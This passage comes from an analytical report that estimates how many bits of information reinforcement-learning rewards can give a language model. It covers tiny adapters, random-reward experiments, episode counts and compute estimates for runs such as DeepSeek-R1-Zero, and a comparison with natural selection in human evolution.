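Subtracting a group average complicates the count, because each advantage then depends on the other attempts' rewards and can take many values. But a group's 32 advantages are all calculated from 32 pass-or-fail rewards, so together they hold at most 32 bits. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) therefore states the limit per problem as k × H, where k is the number of attempts and H is the entropy of one reward.

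Thinking Machines Lab applied the argument to its own training on MATH, a set of competition problems. With about 10,000 problems and 32 attempts at each, the run could deliver at most 320,000 bits, assuming a pass rate of 50% throughout. At a pass rate of 10%, the maximum would be 150,000 bits, and at 1% only 26,000 (this report's calculation).

Repeated attempts at the same problem lower the ceiling further, as in the earlier example of a question with 16 possible answers. If every MATH problem were like that one, the 10,000 answers would hold 4 bits each, or 40,000 bits in total, however many attempts the model made (own arithmetic).

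### Where an episode can deliver more

The premise that the advantage has few values fails when rewards are graded. A score from 0 to 10 in whole points can deliver up to 3.5 bits (log₂ 11). A coding task with 100 tests can deliver up to 6.7 bits if the reward is the number of tests passed (own arithmetic). These limits are generous because scores tend to cluster and, if the grader is inconsistent, part of the entropy comes from the grader's errors. *TUDUM* used several rewards and normalised each separately, which in principle allows one bit for each pass-or-fail component.

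Scoring each step of an attempt separately raises the limit again. Fifty pass-or-fail steps could deliver up to 50 bits, though usually fewer, because a sound step makes the next one more likely to be sound. Step scores from people or a proof checker can add information about which reasoning is correct. Scores from a second model that learned only from the same final rewards can help training assign credit within an attempt, but by the data processing inequality they add no information about the reward function.

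A teacher model can provide a signal at every token. In *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning*, Akgül, Kannan and colleagues (2026) studied four pairs of models, each a base model and a version that reinforcement learning had improved at mathematics. They trained a low-rank adapter on the base model to reproduce the improved model's token probabilities. With the adapter trained on 100 randomly chosen problems, the base model matched the improved model's accuracy on MATH-500, a test set from MATH, and GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. One pass-or-fail reward per problem would have delivered at most 100 bits. At 500 tokens per answer, the teacher provided 50,000 sets of probabilities (own arithmetic).

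Tools undermine the premise about S. When the model searches the web or runs programs, the episode contains text the model did not write, and S depends on that text too. If an error message shows what a hidden test checks for, the direction of the update can carry that information into the weights independently of the reward. At one bit per token, a 1,000-token web page would contain a thousand times as much information as a pass-or-fail reward (own arithmetic). Training usually does not teach the model to predict the tool's output, but the tokens the model writes afterwards often repeat or depend on it. Thinking Machines Lab acknowledges that its estimate may apply only to policy gradient methods, and that methods that train a model to predict its observations could extract more information from each episode.

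Nobody appears to have measured how much information from tools ends up in the weights. The measure of retained information defined earlier excludes this information because it treats the text of every attempt as already known.

### The model's own text and the choice of tasks

Even when an attempt is thousands of tokens long, only its one-bit reward indicates whether to make the text more or less likely, because the model produced the text from its own probabilities.

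Suppose a model answers A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time. In the usual parametrisation, reinforcing a sampled A pushes the model towards A by 0.3 units, and reinforcing a sampled B pushes it away from A by 0.7. If every answer gets the same reward, the average push is 0.7 × 0.3 − 0.3 × 0.7, which is zero (own arithmetic). If only A earns a reward, the pushes no longer cancel. Morris and colleagues explain that the effects of text features that go with high rewards build up over many attempts, while the effects of irrelevant features tend to cancel.

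*Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proves a stronger result for rewards decided by coin toss. Such rewards carry no information about which answers are correct. Training never uses the answer checker, so replacing it with any other would not change the range of possible training runs. Each reward can still have an entropy of one bit, so reward entropy is only an upper limit on how much a model could learn about a task.

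Accuracy can nevertheless rise when rewards are random. Mao and colleagues trained saved versions of the language model OLMo-2 on artificial arithmetic problems with random rewards. One version, saved early in a late pretraining stage that used more carefully selected text, started at 13.5% accuracy. Four of its eight runs reached between 59% and 77.5%, and the average gain was 26.8 percentage points. But only three of the 12 versions tested from that stage gained more than 10 points on average, and the worst lost 11.8. Choosing the best of eight runs by testing them would use information about correctness, but at most log₂ 8 = 3 bits (own arithmetic).

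Genuine rewards made much more difference to the version from just before that stage. Its accuracy started at 2.5% and rose by an average of 79.5 points with genuine rewards, compared with 4.3 points with random ones. An accuracy gain is therefore a poor measure of how much information the rewards delivered, since some models can improve by a similar amount when the rewards deliver none.

The prompts also contribute. Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, show the reasoning and give the answer in a set format. Under random rewards, the accuracy of one version of the model rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. When the whole prompt was random tokens, its accuracy stayed between 14.5% and 23%. The instruction was enough, without a question, to bring out behaviour that training could strengthen.

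Choosing which tasks to include can also supply information. *TUDUM* made 4,522 decisions to keep or drop a question, based on whether the model's answers were correct. Those decisions could hold up to about 4,500 bits (own arithmetic), which a count of rewards during training would miss.

Mao and colleagues point out that a mathematical question already determines its answer, so in Shannon's sense the answer adds no information. A learner with unlimited computing power could predict every reward, so the rewards would give it zero bits. The entropies above apply to a learner that cannot work out the answers and knows only how often it succeeds.

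### How far training falls short of the ceiling

Tan and colleagues tested how much a model learns from rewards by hiding random two-digit codes, each containing 6.6 bits, and eight-digit numbers, each containing 26.4 bits, in its training tasks. Each secret appeared in between one and 64 tasks. Supervised training, which shows the model the correct answer, stored 92% of the information in the two-digit codes and 60% of that in the eight-digit numbers, while GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method, stored none of either.

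The model never guessed an eight-digit number correctly, so it was never rewarded for one. For a two-digit code that appeared 64 times, the model made 1,536 attempts, and up to ten of them were correct. One rewarded match is enough to identify a code completely. Yet even for the code that the model guessed correctly ten times, training reduced the number of bits needed to encode it by only 0.48. GRPO makes a small adjustment after each reward without computing what the reward implies, so it can leave most of the available information unused.

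The one-bit ceiling mainly restricts what a model can learn about answers it rarely produces. If the model already gives an answer often, frequent rewards can strengthen it repeatedly, because each rewarded attempt contains the whole answer. On three-digit addition, where the base model was right 77% of the time, GRPO stored the 57 bits mentioned earlier, compared with 193 for supervised training at similar accuracy.

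### Rank-1 adapters

The number of values that training can adjust also limits how much information the weights retain. A low-rank adapter replaces a weight matrix W with W + γBA, where γ is a fixed scale and A and B are much smaller matrices. At rank 1, the smallest setting, B is one column and A is one row. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, training then adjusts 8,192 numbers instead of 16.8 million (own arithmetic).

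Thinking Machines Lab used adapters of different ranks to train Llama-3.1-8B, a base model with eight billion weights, on MATH and GSM8K. Rank-1 adapters reached the same peak accuracy as full fine-tuning, in which every weight can change. The researchers chose Llama because Qwen's developers had pretrained it on data that improves its mathematical ability, which makes it harder to tell what reinforcement learning added.

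They then trained Qwen3-8B-base on DeepMath, a larger and generally harder set of problems. With the best learning rate for each setup, the model improved in almost the same way with adapters of different sizes as with full fine-tuning. Results were also similar on problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME mathematics competitions. With both methods, the model's answers grew longer, and it began to check its work and go back to correct mistakes.

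These results fit the one-bit argument but are a weak test of it. A rank-1 adapter for Llama-3.1-8B has about three million trained numbers, which can hold six million bits at two bits each. That is almost 19 times the 320,000-bit ceiling for the MATH run, so the adapter would have had room even if each episode delivered ten bits (own arithmetic).

Other groups have reported similar results. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes a 1.5-billion-weight model whose reasoning improved substantially with adapter training that cost about $9. It also cites work in which adapters matched or slightly beat full fine-tuning at teaching a 7-billion-weight model from human preferences.

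### Thirteen trained numbers

Morris and colleagues made the adapters far smaller. Their method, TinyLoRA, changes each weight matrix to

W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + … + vᵤPᵤ)Vᵀ

The matrices U, Σ and V come from the singular value decomposition of W, which orders its directions by strength. The main experiments keep only the top two directions. Each P is a fixed random matrix. Training adjusts only the coefficients v, which many layers can share, so a whole model can have as few as one trained number.

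Morris and colleagues applied this to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had already been trained to follow instructions. GRPO with 13 trained numbers raised its accuracy on GSM8K from 76% to 91%. At 16 bits each, those numbers take up 26 bytes, or 208 bits. Supervised training on solutions reached 83% with 13 numbers. With 120 numbers, GRPO reached 95% and supervised training 84%. They suggest that supervised training needs more trained numbers because the model has to imitate every token of a solution, including wording irrelevant to getting the answer right.

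The 15-point gain may overstate how much the model learned about mathematics. For a separate set of experiments, the same paper lists the untrained model's GSM8K accuracy as 88.2%, a figure from another group's evaluation. Against that baseline, training 13 numbers added less than four points. If the two evaluations used different prompts, much of the 15-point gain could have come from learning to answer in the expected format.

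The separate experiments used 8,523 of the hardest problems in a mathematics collection for training and six benchmarks for testing. The table gives average accuracy, with the number of trained parameters in brackets. The results for the untrained and fully trained models come from the other group.

| Model | Untrained | Smallest adapter shown | Larger adapter | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
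| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 32.7% | 37.1% (16) | 46.1% (504) | 48.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 40.3% | 50.1% (13) | 53.2% (196) | 55.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 37.2% | 43.7% (196) | 52.8% (392) | 59.5% |

For the 7B Instruct model, training 13 numbers produced about two-thirds of the gain from full fine-tuning, and training 196 produced 87%. On MATH-500, training 13 numbers raised accuracy from 64.6% to 74.6%, compared with 78.2% for full fine-tuning. The Math model needed 392 numbers to reach 70% of its full gain (own arithmetic). The score on the 2024 AIME rose from 3.3% to 16%, but that test has only 30 problems.

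### What a sufficient update limits

Anyone with the base model, the random matrices and the training code could reproduce the 91% model from the 208 bits in its adapter. There are only 2²⁰⁸ possible adapters of that size, so the trained one can hold at most 208 bits of information about the rewards. The training run made three passes over 7,500 problems with four attempts at each, for a total of 90,000 episodes and a ceiling of 90,000 bits. The adapter therefore kept at most about 0.2% of that ceiling (own arithmetic).

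Choices made outside the adapter add little information. Morris and colleagues tried seven learning rates at each size and kept the best, which adds at most log₂ 7, or 2.8 bits. Choosing the most accurate of a thousand complete set-ups would have added only about ten bits (own arithmetic).

The 208-bit cap leaves the adapter too little room to memorise thousands of answers. By a standard statistical bound, there is at least a 95% chance that its accuracy on new problems of the same kind is no more than ten percentage points below its accuracy on the 7,500 training problems (own arithmetic). The same calculation for all 7.6 billion weights would give no guarantee. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses the same kind of adapter to derive similar guarantees.

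These figures are relative to the base model. The 208 bits exclude the ability to do arithmetic or read a question, just as the count for human evolution excludes what the ape ancestor already had. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the knowledge and only needed to change its style, for example by writing longer answers.

The cap also applies only to the information this gain required. Full fine-tuning on the same rewards might leave far more information in the weights, including traces of individual rewards that don't affect accuracy.

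### Replications and counterexamples

The most extensive independent test found that tiny adapters work well on some models and hardly at all on others. *How Low Can You Go* (Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues, 2026) reports 2,098 training runs on ten models from four families. On the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, training four numbers with GRPO raised the MATH-500 score by 6.9 points, and training 256 raised it by 16.9. An ordinary adapter with 81 million numbers raised it by 28.5. Four numbers therefore gave about a quarter of the ordinary adapter's gain, and 256 gave about 60% (own arithmetic).

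On Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B, training four or fewer parameters gained at most 1.9 points. Morris and colleagues had found a similar difference between model families. With fewer than five trained parameters, Llama barely improved on GSM8K, and it needed about 500 to reach 85%. They note that Qwen's pretraining data may have included similar problems. If so, part of the small update may only help the model recall that material.

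Kulkarni and colleagues also found little to gain on the Instruct version of Qwen2.5-7B. Even an ordinary adapter added only 2.9 points, whereas Morris and colleagues list a gain of 13.6 points on MATH-500 from full fine-tuning. Differences in set-up may have contributed to the gap. Kulkarni and colleagues limited answers to 1,024 tokens, while Morris and colleagues allowed at least 3,072, so any benefit from longer reasoning would have been harder to see in Kulkarni's tests. The disagreement is another reason to doubt that the original gains reflect mathematical ability alone.

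Kulkarni and colleagues also replaced GRPO with a method that uses much less of the information in the rewards. It tries an adapter on 256 problems, records only how many were solved, and uses a statistical model of the results so far to choose the next adapter. Each batch therefore provides at most eight bits, instead of up to 256. With four trained numbers on the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, this method gained 10.3 points on MATH-500, compared with GRPO's 6.9. A typical GRPO run used 101,000 attempts, which would provide about 3,200 bits under this method (own arithmetic), so a gain of this size did not require GRPO's larger supply of reward information.

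There is less evidence outside mathematics. *Behavioral Steering of Vision-Language-Action Models in the Low-Parameter Regime* (2026) applies adapters with anywhere from a handful to a few hundred trained numbers to a robot-control model, to change how high the robot carries objects. The robot can already carry objects, so this doesn't test whether tiny adapters can hold new skills.

### Small changes in text and in weights

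Akgül and colleagues measured the effect of reinforcement learning on text by checking, at each position in the base model's answers, whether the trained model would have preferred a different token. It preferred a different one at only 1% to 4% of positions, and its choice was almost always among the base model's top five. The base model tended to be uncertain how to continue at these positions.

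Replacing the base model's token with the trained model's wherever the two disagreed raised the base model's accuracy to that of the trained model. This was nearly guaranteed, because those replacements reproduce the trained model's own answer. The useful findings are that so few replacements were needed and that random replacements did not help.

If corrections change only 2% of the positions in a 500-token answer, specifying where they occur and which of five tokens to use at each still takes about 94 bits (own arithmetic). But the same weights produce the corrections in every answer, so adding up those bits across answers would greatly overstate how much information the weights hold.

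Akgül and colleagues then trained models directly on those uncertain positions, using a few hundred correct and incorrect attempts by the base model at tens of problems. On six mathematics benchmarks, the resulting models matched or beat models trained with full reinforcement learning. A few hundred right-or-wrong labels deliver at most a few hundred bits, not counting the bits used to select the problems.

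Changes to the weights can also be sparse or low-rank. Morris and colleagues cite earlier work in which reinforcement learning made small changes to only a relatively small part of the network. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) found that keeping only a rank-1 part of the weight change from full training recovered the trained model's reasoning preferences.

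Neither sparsity nor low rank tightly limits how much information the weight changes can hold. If training changed 5% of the weights in a model with 7.6 billion of them, identifying those weights alone would take about 2.2 billion bits (own arithmetic). That is thousands of times more than the rewards in the MATH example could deliver. Most of the pattern of changed weights would have come from the text of the attempts, which determines the direction of every update, and would contain no information about the rewards.

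### Why a broad run may retain more

A large developer's training run usually covers many kinds of task, including programming, tool use and long projects. If the same change of style helps with all of them, a small update could be enough. But if a run taught 1,000 unrelated skills, each needing 208 bits, the total would be 208,000 bits (own arithmetic). Nobody knows how much such skills overlap, and experiments on mathematics alone cannot settle the question.

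The base model's starting ability also matters. The small updates worked best where the model already solved many of the problems, so training could make existing methods more reliable. A run that gradually introduces harder tasks might build skills that the base model never showed, and these could need larger updates. Even within mathematics, later gains took many more parameters per point. For the 7B Instruct model, the first 13 parameters added 9.8 points on average, the next 183 added 3.1, and full fine-tuning added another 2.0 (own arithmetic).

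Morris and colleagues found that larger Qwen models could get within 5% of full fine-tuning's performance with fewer trained parameters. They suggest that models with trillions of weights may need only a handful of trained parameters for many tasks. The scores reported here come from models with about eight billion weights or fewer, so applying the trend to the largest models is a large extrapolation.

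## How many episodes a large training run contains

DeepSeek-R1-Zero is the best-documented large run. The Chinese company DeepSeek released this reasoning model in January 2025, having trained it from its base model, DeepSeek-V3, by reinforcement learning alone. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company's own paper, training took 10,400 steps, and in each step the model made 16 attempts at each of 32 questions:

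10,400 × 32 × 16 = 5,324,800 episodes

Thinking Machines Lab also arrives at 5.3 million. The model generated its attempts in rounds of 8,192, and DeepSeek split each round into 16 batches of 512. DeepSeek's paper defines a step as a single update of the weights, and each step used one batch. The run therefore had 650 rounds, which again gives 5.3 million episodes (own arithmetic). Counting a full round for every step would wrongly give 85 million.

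The training went through its question set 1.6 times, which implies about 208,000 different questions and 26 attempts at each (own arithmetic). The later model, DeepSeek-R1, went through further stages of reinforcement learning. One stage lasted 1,700 steps and kept most of the earlier settings. If the batch size stayed the same, that stage contained about 870,000 episodes (own arithmetic).

### Other runs with published figures

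The largest open study of how reinforcement learning scales comes from Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. They trained a model with eight billion weights on mathematics problems for 7,400 steps, using 100,000 GPU-hours. (A GPU is the type of chip that does most AI training, and a GPU-hour is one such chip running for an hour.)

The run probably had 15 million episodes, assuming that the batch size the paper gives as "2048 prompts" means 2,048 attempts. If it means 2,048 prompts with 16 attempts at each, the run had 242 million. The usual batch in the study was 768 attempts, and the paper describes its larger batches as 2.5 times that size. That is 1,920 attempts, which is close to 2,048 and far below the 32,768 that the larger figure implies. The larger figure would also require the chips to finish each attempt in about a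 fifth of the time that the smaller runs needed (own arithmetic).

Most academic runs are far shorter. *Self-ReSET* (2026) trained models to recover when their reasoning turned unsafe. *Beyond Reward Engineering* (2026) trained models on questions about long documents, and *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026) trained models to plan trips using tools. The table gives the counts for these and other runs, with dashes for missing figures. The episode counts are this report's own calculations.

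| Run | Active weights | Steps | Attempts per step | Episodes | Token limit per attempt | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 37 billion | 10,400 | 512 | 5.3 million | 32,768, later 65,536 | 101,000 |
| Khatri and colleagues, largest run | 8 billion | 7,400 | 2,048 (probably) | 15 million | about 14,000 | 100,000 |
| Khatri and colleagues, Llama-4 Scout | 17 billion | 7,100 | 768 or 2,048 | 5.5 or 14.5 million | about 14,000 | 50,000 |
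| ProRL, as Khatri and colleagues describe it | 1.5 billion | about 2,000 | 64 or more | 128,000 or more | — | 16,000 |
| Thinking Machines Lab, MATH | 8 billion | — | — | 320,000 | — | — |
| *Self-ReSET* | 7–8 billion | about 141 | 1,024 | 144,000 | 8,192 | 150 |
| *Beyond Reward Engineering*, 8B model | 8 billion | 100 | 1,024 | 102,400 | 16,000, plus up to 64,000 of input | 800 |
| *Beyond Reward Engineering*, 30B model | 3 billion | 50 | 1,024 | 51,200 | 16,000, plus up to 64,000 of input | 448 |
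| *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents*, 7B model | 7 billion | about 156 | 256 | 40,000 | 30,000 in total | — |

A model's "active" weights are the ones it uses to process a given token. A mixture-of-experts model routes each token through a small part of the network. DeepSeek-V3, for example, uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion weights per token.

The number of episodes does not show how varied the training was. The 15 million episodes in the largest run by Khatri and colleagues covered about 52,000 problems, or roughly 290 attempts per problem, compared with 26 for R1-Zero (own arithmetic). Attempts per problem varied widely because their method stopped using a problem once the model solved it at least 90% of the time. Repeated attempts lower the maximum information the rewards can provide, so the larger run's maximum may not have been proportionately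 higher.

The number of episodes needed to learn a given skill also varies. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) trained a model to research questions and write reports, scoring each report against a detailed list of criteria. After 140 training steps, the model matched the average score that an earlier system, DR Tulu, had reached after 1,900 steps and 6.8 times as many attempts. Evidently, better tasks and scoring can make much of this repetition unnecessary.

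### Estimating the count from compute

The developers of closed frontier models do not publish episode counts. Toby Ord, writing for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, notes that the major laboratories don't usually publish the number of tokens per episode either. The count therefore has to come from an estimate of the computation involved:

episodes = training compute / (8 × active weights × tokens per episode)

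Compute here means the total number of arithmetic operations. To generate one token, the model multiplies each active weight by a number and adds the result to a running sum, which takes two operations per weight. To learn from that token, the training program runs the text through the model again, which takes another two operations per weight. It then works backwards through the network to calculate how each weight should change, which takes about four more. The total is about eight operations per active weight for each token, six of them for learning.

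In an illustrative case, a developer spends 10²⁶ operations on a model with 100 billion active weights. At 20,000 tokens per episode, each episode takes 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations, and the run has about 6 billion episodes. At one million tokens per episode, the run has 125 million episodes (own arithmetic).

The factor of eight is approximate. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, also uses eight in *What went into training DeepSeek R1*, but splits it differently. It counts four operations for generating, because DeepSeek-V3's attention mechanism, the part of the network that relates each token to earlier ones, needs an unusually large amount of compute. It counts four more for the backward pass and none for a second forward pass. Including the second forward pass would bring the total to ten. R1-Zero's training also compared the model with a frozen reference copy, which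 adds about two more. At 12 operations per weight, the same compute would produce a third fewer episodes (own arithmetic).

Discarding attempts has the opposite effect. Khatri and colleagues removed groups in which all attempts passed or all failed, since these produce no update. Discarded attempts use two operations per weight instead of eight. If half of all attempts were discarded before the learning stage, the same compute would cover 60% more episodes (own arithmetic). These corrections are small compared with the uncertainty about compute and episode length.

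### Testing the formula on open runs

R1-Zero provides a direct test, because DeepSeek disclosed the number of episodes and the hardware. Training used 512 Nvidia H800 chips for about 198 hours, or roughly 101,000 GPU-hours. Converting GPU-hours into operations requires the chip's peak speed and its utilisation, the share of that speed that goes into useful arithmetic. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* gives a peak of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second for the H800 and assumes a utilisation of 5% to 20% in reinforcement learning.

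On those assumptions, R1-Zero's training took between 1.8 × 10²² and 7.2 × 10²² operations. Epoch AI estimated from a chart that attempts averaged about 4,000 tokens during the first 8,000 steps. The formula then gives 15 to 61 million episodes, 3 to 11 times the true number (own arithmetic).

Part of the error probably comes from the average length. Attempts had grown to about 8,000 tokens by the end of the period Epoch AI examined, and became much longer after step 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the length limit. An average of 8,000 tokens over the whole run would lower the estimate to between 8 and 30 million. Even then, the estimate would match the true count only if utilisation were about 3.5%, which is below the assumed range (own arithmetic).

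Low utilisation is unsurprising, because generating text uses chips inefficiently. The model produces tokens one at a time, and a training step may have to wait for its longest attempt to finish. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) found that generation took 49% of the average step time on ordinary tasks and 58% on tasks with long reasoning, although by the formula generation should account for only a quarter of the operations.

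Khatri and colleagues assigned 64 of their 80 chips to generation and 16 to learning. If both groups were always busy and did their expected shares of the work, each learning chip performed 12 times as many useful operations as each generating chip (own arithmetic).

The formula works better for *Self-ReSET*, whose typical run took about 150 GPU-hours on Nvidia H100 chips. If the chips had the same peak speed and utilisation range, and every episode reached the 8,192-token limit, the formula gives 51,000 to 204,000 episodes for a model with eight billion weights. The actual number was 144,000. Shorter episodes would raise the estimate, but at half the maximum length the range would still include the actual number (own arithmetic).

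The formula can be wrong by a factor of ten when applied to GPU-hours, and it overestimated the number of episodes in the one large run tested here. Guessing the training settings can produce a much larger error. Before DeepSeek published the details, Epoch AI assumed that R1-Zero used the same settings as an earlier DeepSeek model, with 1,024 questions per step and 64 attempts at each. Over 8,000 steps, that would have been 524 million episodes, about 100 times the number DeepSeek later reported (own arithmetic). Epoch AI did warn that the batch size was the largest uncertainty in its calculation.

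Epoch AI's cost estimate was much closer, at about $1 million for the computing used in R1-Zero's reinforcement learning. At its assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour, 101,000 GPU-hours would cost about $200,000. The estimate was only five times too high because Epoch AI also assumed that the chips ran far more efficiently than they did (own arithmetic). An estimate for a closed run could therefore give a plausible cost and still be badly wrong about the number of episodes.

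### Reinforcement learning's share of training compute

Pretraining DeepSeek-V3 took 2.664 million GPU-hours, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). R1-Zero's reinforcement learning added almost 4% to that. The original V3's final training stage, which combined supervised examples with reinforcement learning, took only 5,000 GPU-hours, a twentieth as many as R1-Zero's reinforcement learning (own arithmetic).

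The share looks much smaller when measured in operations. Epoch AI puts V3's pretraining at about 3 × 10²⁴ operations. At an average length of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, R1-Zero's 5.3 million episodes required about 6 × 10²¹ to 13 × 10²¹, or 0.2% to 0.4% as many (own arithmetic). Reinforcement learning's share of a model's training can therefore differ greatly depending on whether it is measured in chip time or operations.

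The amount has grown quickly in frontier models. Khatri and colleagues cite a more than tenfold increase between OpenAI's o1 and o3, and a similar jump between xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4. Open runs are probably smaller than those at the leading companies. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in one year as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, and that OpenAI spent even more. But company budgets are weak evidence of the size of any single run, since final training runs account for only a minority of spending on research compute.

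The illustrative case's 10²⁶ operations are about 10,000 times the computation used for R1-Zero and more than 30 times that used for V3's entire pretraining. At 10% utilisation, 100,000 H800 chips would need about four months. R1-Zero seems to have achieved roughly 2% utilisation if its attempts averaged 4,000 tokens, and at that rate the same chips would need nearly two years (own arithmetic). Newer chips are faster, so the largest companies could carry out a run of this size, but the figure is an assumption and not an estimate of any particular model's training.

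### Why longer tasks can mean fewer episodes

In his October 2025 essay, Ord took 10,000 tokens or more as a reasonable episode length for early reasoning models, based partly on the 12,000 to 23,000 tokens that versions of DeepSeek-R1 used on competition problems. Those figures come from finished models, which reason at greater length than they did early in training, so R1-Zero's average during training was probably lower.

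Long tasks on a computer need far more tokens. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, allowed OpenAI's o3 about 16 million tokens of input and output per task. With that allowance, o3 succeeded half the time on tasks that take a person about 1.5 hours. Ord guessed that such a task would take about one million tokens of output.

Models have since become able to complete longer tasks. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (METR, May 2026) gives an early version of Claude Mythos Preview a time horizon of 16 hours or more, at least ten times the figure for o3. If token use rose in proportion, a training episode at the limit of such a model's ability could take ten million tokens (own arithmetic). That may be too high, because a more capable model might need fewer tokens for the same work, and developers don't have to train a model only on the longest tasks it can complete.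 The open agent runs in the table still use tens of thousands of tokens per episode.

Longer episodes reduce the count. Suppose a developer increases compute tenfold, from 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ operations, while the average episode grows from 20,000 tokens to one million. The number of episodes then falls from about 6 billion to 1.25 billion (own arithmetic).

An attempt's length includes the text the model reads as well as the text it writes, because the model has to process both. In *Beyond Reward Engineering*, an attempt could include up to 64,000 tokens of input and 16,000 of output, so counting only the output could understate its length fivefold. For an agent, the input includes web pages, error messages and the results of earlier commands.

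Attention adds further computation, because the model has to compare each new token with a growing amount of preceding text. Epoch AI estimates that in Llama 3 70B, which uses conventional attention, attention takes about as much arithmetic as the weights do once the text reaches 50,000 tokens. In DeepSeek-V3, this happens at about 5,000 tokens during generation. In a million-token episode, the average token has 500,000 others before it. At Llama's rate, attention would take about ten times as much arithmetic as the formula allows for the weights, which would cut the illustrative 125 million episodes to about 11 million (own arithmetic). Developers can avoid much of this by shortening or summarising the earlier text, or by having the model attend to only part of it, so 11 million is pessimistic.

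Time is a separate constraint because more chips can run more attempts at once but cannot easily make one attempt finish sooner. At 50 tokens per second, the speed Epoch AI uses for R1, a million-token attempt takes over five and a half hours. A 100-day run that waited for each batch before updating the model could make only about 430 updates. Khatri and colleagues let generation continue while the weights changed, and found that letting training run up to eight updates ahead of generation worked best. At that setting, the 100-day run could make about 3,500 updates, but would need around 36,000 attempts per update to reach 125 million attempts (own arithmetic).

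Each training step already takes a long time on large models. *MoE Proxy Models for Low-Cost Failure Reproduction and Diagnosis* (2026) reports that one step of reinforcement learning on DeepSeek-V3.2 took about 50 minutes on 512 AI chips. At that pace, R1-Zero's 10,400 steps would have taken almost a year instead of eight days (own arithmetic). The two runs used different kinds of chips, and the DeepSeek-V3.2 run may have used larger batches, so this comparison doesn't show how much longer each attempt took.

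Developers nonetheless have good reasons to accept fewer, longer episodes. Khatri and colleagues found that the average pass rate R on new problems of the same kind follows an S-shaped curve as compute C increases:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the starting pass rate, A is the level at which it stops rising, C_mid is the compute that produces half the possible gain, and B controls how steeply the curve climbs. In one comparison, B was about 2 for the recommended method. With that value, three times C_mid produces 90% of the possible gain and ten times produces 99% (own arithmetic). Further attempts at the same problems would then add almost nothing to the pass rate.

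When Khatri and colleagues increased the maximum length of an attempt from about 14,000 tokens to 32,000, the model improved more slowly at first, but its performance eventually reached a higher limit. Llama-4 Scout, a larger model, surpassed the final performance of the eight-billion-weight model using a sixth of its reinforcement-learning compute. A developer with a larger budget may therefore spend much of it on longer attempts or a larger model, both of which raise the cost of each episode.

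### A low, middle and high count

The low case, R1-Zero, is the only one of the three based on a published count. The other two come from the compute formula with 100 billion active weights (own arithmetic).

| Case | Compute for reinforcement learning | Tokens per episode | Episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low: DeepSeek-R1-Zero | about 10²² operations | 4,000–8,000 on average | 5.3 million |
| Middle | 10²⁶ operations | 1 million | 125 million |
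| High | 10²⁶ operations | 20,000 | 6 billion |

A run of 10²⁵ operations, rather than 10²⁶, would also give the middle count of 125 million episodes if each episode were 100,000 tokens long. This combination may be more realistic for a run that mixes short mathematics problems with longer programming tasks. The high case requires a developer to spend a very large budget almost entirely on short problems. The model would need to make billions of attempts at questions that remained neither too easy nor too hard for it. With a set of 208,000 questions like R1-Zero's, it would have to attempt each question about 30,000 times.

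A larger run could have fewer episodes than R1-Zero. A run of 10²⁵ operations with ten million tokens per episode would have 1.25 million episodes, despite using around 1,000 times as much compute as R1-Zero (own arithmetic).

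## The two totals compared, with their uncertainty

DeepSeek-R1-Zero's 5.3 million episodes could have provided up to 5.3 million bits, while the middle estimate of the upper limit for the human lineage is 150 million bits. Although both figures are in bits, they measure different things, so the first step is to convert them to a common measure.

### Matching the units

Entropy measures all the uncertainty in an outcome, including luck, whereas the cost of selection measures only the effect of heritable differences in fitness. If half the animals in a population die young entirely by accident, each animal's fate has one bit of entropy, but the cost of selection is zero.

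One solution is to calculate the entropy of each individual's reproductive outcome. In the idealised population that defines Ne, every child has two parents picked at random, so an individual has two children on average and a 13.5% chance of having none. Whether an individual has any children therefore has an entropy of 0.57 bits, and the exact number of children has an entropy of 2.5 bits. The yes-or-no version is more like a pass-or-fail reward. Over 2.5 billion effective lives, it gives 1.4 billion bits, compared with 2.5 million for R1-Zero at a pass rate of 10% (own arithmetic). Births outnumber effective lives, so the true entropy on the human side was higher.

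The other solution is to calculate a cost of selection for training. Imagine a method that keeps a model's successful attempts, discards the failures and trains the model to imitate what is left. If the pass rate is p, successes make up a share p of all attempts but everything that is kept, so their relative fitness is 1/p. The cost is then log₂(1/p) bits for each attempt kept, or

p log₂(1/p) bits per attempt made

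This is 0.5 bits at a 50% pass rate, 0.33 at 10% and 0.07 at 1% (own arithmetic). It equals the part of the reward's entropy that comes from passes. Policy gradients also use the failures, so the conversion may understate how much information they can extract. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* reports that repeatedly training a model on its own attempts works worse in practice than policy gradients.

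The choice of measure matters much more for evolution than for training. Switching from cost of selection to entropy multiplies the human total by nearly ten, because most of what happens to an animal has little to do with its genes. The same switch multiplies the training total by between 1.25 and 2 (own arithmetic).

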